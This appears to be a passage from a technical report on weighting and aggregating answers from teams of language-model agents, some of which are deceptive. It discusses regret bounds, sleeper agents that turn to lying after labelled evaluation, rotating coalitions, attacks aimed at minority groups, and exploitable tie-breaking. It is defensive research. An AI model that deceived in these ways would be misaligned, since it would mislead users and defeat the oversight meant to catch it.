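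| The median stays within the range of honest scores | Fewer than half of the scores are corrupt | Honest agents read a deceptive argument before scoring |
| Log-odds weights give the best possible vote | Errors are independent, and agents are as reliable as they were on labelled questions | A new task, a model update or a sleeper |
| Agreement between agents reveals their reliability | Errors are independent, and agents do better than guessing | A coalition, above all one that forms a majority |
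| Hedge nearly matches the best agent | The correct answer arrives after every task | Feedback stops, or an attacker influences it |
| Fixed Share nearly matches the best sequence of agents | The best sequence switches rarely | Agents take turns to deceive |
| Separate Hedge weights keep error rates equal | Each agent alone has equal error rates on the groups | One agent serves a group worse |
| Sleeping experts give each group low regret | The owner lists the group and gets feedback on many of its cases | A deceptive agent targets an unlisted or very small group |
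| Low regret on a group becomes low error on its new cases | Cases are independent draws from one population, and agents do not change | A new population, a model update or a sleeper |
| MiniRep limits the total weight of copies of one model | The system knows which model each agent runs on | An attacker registers false information |

Only the regret bounds for Hedge, Fixed Share and sleeping experts hold however the agents change their behaviour. These bounds depend on the aggregator continuing to receive the correct answers, which a service that gives everyday advice may never get.

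### From regret to error on new cases

In 2022, Tosh and Hsu showed how to turn a regret bound for sleeping experts into a limit on every group's error rate on new cases. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler, four-step version that doesn't require setting aside half of the labelled cases for tuning.

1. The owner collects n labelled cases and puts them in any order.
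2. A program keeps one copy of each agent for each group and runs the sleeping-experts algorithm through the cases once. It saves the weights that the algorithm had before each case.
3. When a new person asks a question, the program wakes the copies for that person's groups. In each of the n saved sets, it rescales the weights of the awake copies so that they add up to 1.
4. It averages each agent's share over the n sets and follows one agent, drawn at random with these averages as probabilities.

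For example, if n = 3 and an agent's shares in the saved sets are 50%, 60% and 70%, the program follows that agent with probability 60%.

The proof relies on the saved weights. The weights from before case t depend only on earlier cases, so if every case is an independent draw from the same population, their expected loss on case t equals their error rate on future cases. The same is true of the best agent for the group. The aggregator's excess error is its error rate on the group minus that of this agent. Summing the expected differences in loss between the saved weights and the best agent over the group's cases gives the excess error of the averaged weights, multiplied by the expected number of cases from the group.

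The actual differences add up to the regret on the group. They can differ from the expected ones only by chance, and a standard inequality limits how much. Let R be the regret on a group, m the expected number of cases from it, and G the number of groups. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the excess error on every group is at most

R/m + √(2 ln(G/δ) / m) + ln(G/δ) / m.

The next table applies this formula to 10 agents and 20 groups with δ = 5%. The regret column uses the earlier estimate for 210 copies, which ignores a constant.

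| Expected cases from the group | Regret per case | Allowance for chance | Limit on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 12% | 19% |
| 100 | 23% | 41% | 64% |

Chance contributes more to these limits than regret does, since even an algorithm with no regret would have a limit of 12 percentage points with 1,000 cases from a group. Like the regret bounds, these figures cover the worst case, and real errors may be far smaller. But a limit of 64 points gives a group with 100 cases hardly any protection.

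### Independent cases and unchanging agents

The original regret bound holds for cases in any order and for agents that change at will. The converted bound allows neither, but it covers people who have not asked anything yet and needs no further feedback.

Cases are often dependent in ways that are easy to miss. If 1,000 records come from 100 patients who each asked ten nearly identical questions, the real protection is closer to the last row of the table than to the middle row. An attacker who chooses which questions to submit also breaks the independence assumption.

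The guarantees also require each agent to keep behaving the same way, because the proof treats it as a fixed rule. Suppose a sleeper answers all n labelled cases correctly and then starts to lie. An online aggregator would reduce the sleeper's weight after its errors, but the saved weights do not change. The owner can limit the damage by repeating the conversion with recent cases added, although the old cases will keep the sleeper's weight high until the new ones outweigh them.

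The makeup of a group can change while its name stays the same. Suppose 80% of the dialect speakers in the labelled data live in a city and 20% in the countryside. One agent is wrong on 5% of the city cases and 45% of the rural ones, or 13% overall. A second agent is wrong on 20% of both, so the aggregator follows the first. If the proportions are later reversed, the first agent's error rate rises to 37%, although neither the agent nor either type of case has changed.

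Listing city and rural dialect speakers as separate groups would solve this problem. The aggregator would then follow the first agent in the city and the second in the countryside, and its error rate would be 17% after the change. If the limit holds for each of several non-overlapping groups, it also holds for any mixture of them. It doesn't hold for speakers of another dialect who were absent from the data.

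### How many cases a small group needs

In the formula, the limit on excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. This is called the slow rate. Under more favourable conditions, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the fast rate, and halving it takes twice as many cases.

Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, prove the fast rate when each group has an available rule that is never wrong about it, even if the rule differs between groups. The number of cases required is then roughly proportional to 1/(γε), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population and ε is the largest acceptable error rate. Their method looks for a single classifier that fits all the labelled cases and, on each group, agrees with one of the available rules. They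 also prove that this search is computationally intractable in general, so they suggest training one rule for each group and aggregating the rules.

Perfect rules are rare, but Sun and colleagues show that weaker conditions are enough for the fast rate. One condition, for yes-or-no questions, is that the probability of yes differs from one half by some minimum amount for every case in the group, and that an available rule always picks the likelier answer. Another is that the group's best agent beats every agent that answers differently by a minimum margin, in every part of the group whose members belong to exactly the same groups. The program doesn't have to be told which groups satisfy a condition. Those that do get the fast rate, and the rest keep the slow one.

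A deceptive agent can prevent a group from getting the fast rate. In the earlier example, the agent lied only to elderly dialect speakers, who made up a tenth of the elderly. It was still the best agent for the elderly as a whole, but it was worse than an honest agent for that tenth, so the margin condition fails. Sun and colleagues prove that a margin over the whole group is not enough to guarantee the fast rate, because every method has the slow rate on some problems with such a margin.

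A consistent liar has the opposite effect. If an agent is always right about group A and always wrong about group B on yes-or-no questions, the owner can add a rule that reverses its answers. Each group then has a perfect rule, so the fast rate applies. The liar could prevent this by sometimes telling the truth about group B.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies collections of groups and rules too large to list. Its algorithm searches them using an oracle, a program that finds the combination of a group and a rule that best fits weighted data. The paper multiplies a group's excess error by the group's share of the population, so limiting this product can give small groups very little protection. With a limit of one percentage point, a system could be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the population, even if a perfect rule existed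 for them.

A designer who wants excess error of at most ε in every group must therefore require excess error of at most γε overall. The table shows how the required number of cases scales when ε is 5 percentage points.

| Smallest group's share | Any collection of groups, 1/(γ²ε²) | Few groups per person, 1/(γε²) | Few groups per person and perfect rules, 1/(γε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
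| 1% | 4 million | 40,000 | 2,000 |

To turn these figures into sample sizes, one would have to multiply each by a factor that grows with the variety of rules and groups, and restore the constants and logarithms that the theorems omit. Comparing the rows is more informative. For an arbitrary collection, a group one tenth the size requires a hundred times as much data.

The results in the columns for few groups per person assume that a program can list every group that contains a given person. The number of groups per person, k, adds only its logarithm to the factor. If groups consist of people who share any combination of 20 attributes, k is about a million and its natural logarithm is about 14. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, since the limit on calls to the oracle, 2k/ε, would be about 42 million.

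Okoroafor also proves that no method can do much better in general, however much computing power it has. Any method needs a number of cases at least proportional to (d_G + d_H)/ε², where ε is now the lenient measure. Here d_G and d_H are VC dimensions, which measure the variety of the groups and the rules. A collection's VC dimension is the largest number of cases on which it can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

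A team of language models rarely needs methods designed for large collections of groups. With 10 agents and 20 groups, the sleeping-experts conversion requires only 210 copies, so the owner can use it and get a limit that depends on each group's own number of cases. Large collections matter when nobody knows in advance which groups a deceptive agent might target.

The conversion picks an agent at random, so two patients with identical records may receive different advice. Okoroafor shows how to make the answers consistent, using about the same amount of data, if a program can put the possible inputs in a fixed order.

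### Old weights against new behaviour

The converted bound is no longer guaranteed to hold if the agents' behaviour changes, but the theory does not quantify how much accuracy a system then loses. Stan and Napoletano measured this loss for Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation, which estimates reliabilities from labelled questions and did well against deceivers whose behaviour stayed the same.

In the sleeper test, two of the three agents were honest on the labelled questions and lied afterwards. The per-agent model, which gives each agent a single reliability estimate, was then right on only 17% of yes-or-no claims, compared with 37% for a majority vote. It did worse because its weights were based on the period when the two agents were honest.

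Stan and Napoletano then let the coalition start lying during the labelled period. The per-agent model reached 45% when the coalition lied on 20% of the labelled questions, and 56% when it lied on 30%. The confusion model, which also learns which wrong answers an agent prefers, scored only 26% at the 20% lying rate because it has more numbers to estimate. It overtook the per-agent model at a lying rate of about 60%, and reached 90% when the coalition lied throughout, compared with 72% for the per-agent model.

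They call the exposure narrow because lies over a fifth of the labelled period are enough to reverse the weights. How long that takes depends on how quickly labels arrive. If the owner always uses the latest 500 labelled questions, the coalition must lie on 100 of them before the weights reverse, which would take ten weeks in a service that labels ten questions a week.

An alarm could shorten the response time. The proposed alarm compares the confusion tables from two labelled periods using total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two honest periods differed by 0.033 on average. When the coalition lied in the later period, the difference was 0.358 if it lied on all the questions, 0.074 if it lied on a fifth of them, and 0.036 if it lied on a tenth, which is too close to the honest level to notice.

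Deceivers can also keep lying but choose their wrong answers differently. One set of simulated deceivers chose wrong answers at random, while the language model deceivers chose the wrong answer that was easiest to defend. Stan and Napoletano learned the weights on half of the questions with one kind of deceiver and tested them on the other half with the other kind. The confusion model scored 84.2% on the PubMedQA biomedical questions when the kind of deceiver stayed the same, and between 52.8% and 57.8% on PubMedQA and MMLU when it changed. The per-agent model's range after a change was higher, from 53.1% to 70.8%, because it uses only how often an agent is wrong. Logistic stacking, which had been the best method on MMLU with two deceptive agents, fell to 31.9% in one of the tests.

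In the earlier relabelling test on PubMedQA, the confusion model lost 10 points but still led the per-agent model by 26, so most of its advantage did not depend on the deceivers' preference for particular words.

In a further test, a program picked two of the three agents at random as the deceivers for each claim and made a given share of their recorded moves wrong. The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no claims.

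| Share of the chosen agents' moves made wrong | Majority vote | Per-agent model | Confusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 20% | 67.4% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| 40% | 56.2% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| 60% | 41.0% | 46.9% | 59.9% |
| 80% | 23.2% | 40.2% | 71.6% |
| 100% | 5.5% | 30.4% | 81.1% |

The per-agent model sets each agent's starting estimate by comparing the agent's record with the council's average. Rotation lowers every agent's record equally, so the comparison can't distinguish between agents, and the model still treats them all as slightly better than chance. The confusion model uses each agent's own error rates, so when the chosen agents are always wrong, every agent's record is bad enough that the model reverses the whole council's answers. Moderate attacks are the hardest to counter, and neither model beat a majority vote at the 20% and 40% levels.

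Rotation is plausible wherever agents can swap identities or an attacker can take over different agents from day to day. However, the simulation only edited recorded moves, so deceptive agents had no chance to persuade honest ones.

### Other tasks and other teams

Reliability estimates for honest agents transfer reasonably well to similar tasks. Stan and Napoletano estimated each agent's reliability on two of their three sets of claims and tested the estimates on the third. A model using these per-agent estimates gave better probabilities than a majority vote on all three sets and more correct answers on two. On common misconceptions, its accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 77.9% for the vote. When they applied the estimates to PubMedQA, the model still gave better probabilities but was no longer more accurate. These agents were honest, so the tests don't show whether a deceiver detected on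 one task would also be detected on the next.

They also tried other councils, again without deceivers. With three small open models, the per-agent model scored 70.1% on the claims, compared with 69.2% for a majority vote. It was about one point worse than the vote on both PubMedQA and MMLU, where the three models were about equally good, so weighting them differently could help little. When a very weak model with 1 billion parameters replaced one member of the original council, the per-agent model scored 70.5% and the vote 68.4%. Each council had its own labelled questions, so these results show that the method works for other teams, but not that old weights still work after a model is updated.

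Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep, the reputation system that also rates each current answer, on more kinds of teams and attacks, including four mixes of strong and weak models. With seven strong models and three weak ones, its success carried over between attacks better than between tasks. It beat every competitor in all 28 attack conditions on mathematics and in 25 of 28 on exact emotion labels, but in only 12 of 28 on programming.

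It also did well in some conditions where the attacker controlled highly ranked models. On mathematics, it scored 73% against the best competitor's 55% when the deceivers supported one wrong answer with different arguments, and 69% against 54% when they altered a single boundary value. But on emotion labels, when the best agents searched for the most damaging answer, its partial-credit score was 33.0%, while the beta reputation system scored 35.8%.

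The number of wins overstates the strength of this evidence. All the conditions for a dataset use the same 100 tasks, so the 28 wins are far from independent. Each run also stays within one dataset, so no agent's reputation carries over from mathematics to programming. Every experiment had three deceivers among ten agents, so the results provide little evidence about a larger coalition of deceivers.

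### Small details that change the result

The theorems assume that the aggregator receives the agents' answers and applies a fixed rule to them. In real systems, both steps can go wrong. A common shortcut for multiple-choice questions is to take the last capital letter in a response as the answer. When Stan and Napoletano used it on MMLU, three methods that produce long explanations scored below 25%, the rate of random guessing, because the program was taking letters from the explanations.

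Their handling of ties had a similar effect. With two deceptive agents on PubMedQA, logistic stacking gave two options the same score in up to 22% of its predictions. The program broke these ties alphabetically. This happened to favour the coalition's wrong answers, and a coalition that knew the rule could exploit it. Breaking ties at random raised accuracy from 64.3% to about 75%.

The choice of models can also depend on the required output format. Two of the three small models that Stan and Napoletano first selected could not write their moves in that format, so they had to choose others. A service could suddenly face the same problem when its supplier updates a model, and a program that records unreadable answers as votes would count formatting errors as opinions.

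These faults may affect some groups more than others. If a program fails to read answers in one language more often than in others, speakers of that language are effectively served by a smaller team of agents.

### The missing test for minority groups

No published test appears to measure whether protection for a minority group holds in a new setting while deceptive agents attack that group. The tests of Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation and MiniRep measure accuracy over whole datasets. The fairness experiments with language model agents described above measure gaps between groups, but they don't combine an attack on one group with weights learned in another setting.

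Average accuracy can hide exactly this failure. Suppose three honest agents are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. A sleeper is right on 99% of the labelled cases in both groups, and group B makes up 10% of all cases. Even if the owner keeps separate weights for each group, the sleeper's weight of 4.60 exceeds the honest agents' combined 4.16, so it decides every answer. It then starts to lie, but only to group B. The overall error rate becomes

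0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

A majority vote among the three honest agents is wrong 10.4% of the time. The two systems would look about equally good in a test that compared only these averages, although one of them is always wrong for group B.

The alarm described above could also miss this sleeper. If the owner computes it for all cases together, a complete betrayal of group B changes only a tenth of them, and the alarm barely moved at that level. The owner would need a separate alarm for group B.

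A suitable experiment could use medical questions written in both a standard language and a regional dialect. Each question would have the same correct answer in both versions, so harder questions could not explain a difference in accuracy. Dialect questions would make up 10% of the stream. Five agents would answer, one or two of them deceptive, and the system would save their first answers before they read one another's. Researchers could then measure wrong votes and persuasion separately.

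The aggregators would learn from one set of labelled cases. The researchers would then test them on fresh cases with no change, and again after each of these changes:

- The deceptive agents begin to lie to dialect speakers only.
- They keep lying but choose different wrong answers.
- The questions move from medicine to another subject, such as housing law.
- A different model replaces one of the honest agents.
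- The dialect speakers come from another region.

The experiment would need a control condition in which the liar tells the same number of lies, spread at random over both groups. This would separate the effect of targeting a minority from the effect of having a liar in the team.

The comparison should include a majority vote, one set of weights for everyone, separate fixed weights for each group, and a sleeping-experts algorithm that continues to receive feedback. For each method, the researchers would measure the error rate on dialect questions and compare it with that of the best available agent or vote for that group. For the methods that keep learning, they would also count how many dialect speakers receive wrong answers before the system recovers. If recovery takes 23 dialect questions, as in the earlier sleeper example, the service will handle about 230 questions in total before it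 recovers.

The experiment would have to be larger than existing ones. It would need about 700 dialect questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Drawing that many at random from the stream would take 7,000 questions, so the researchers should add dialect questions and reweight the averages. Using the same questions in every condition would reduce the number further. A tenth of MiniRep's 100 tasks is only ten cases, and an error rate of 20% measured on ten cases has a standard error of 13 percentage points.
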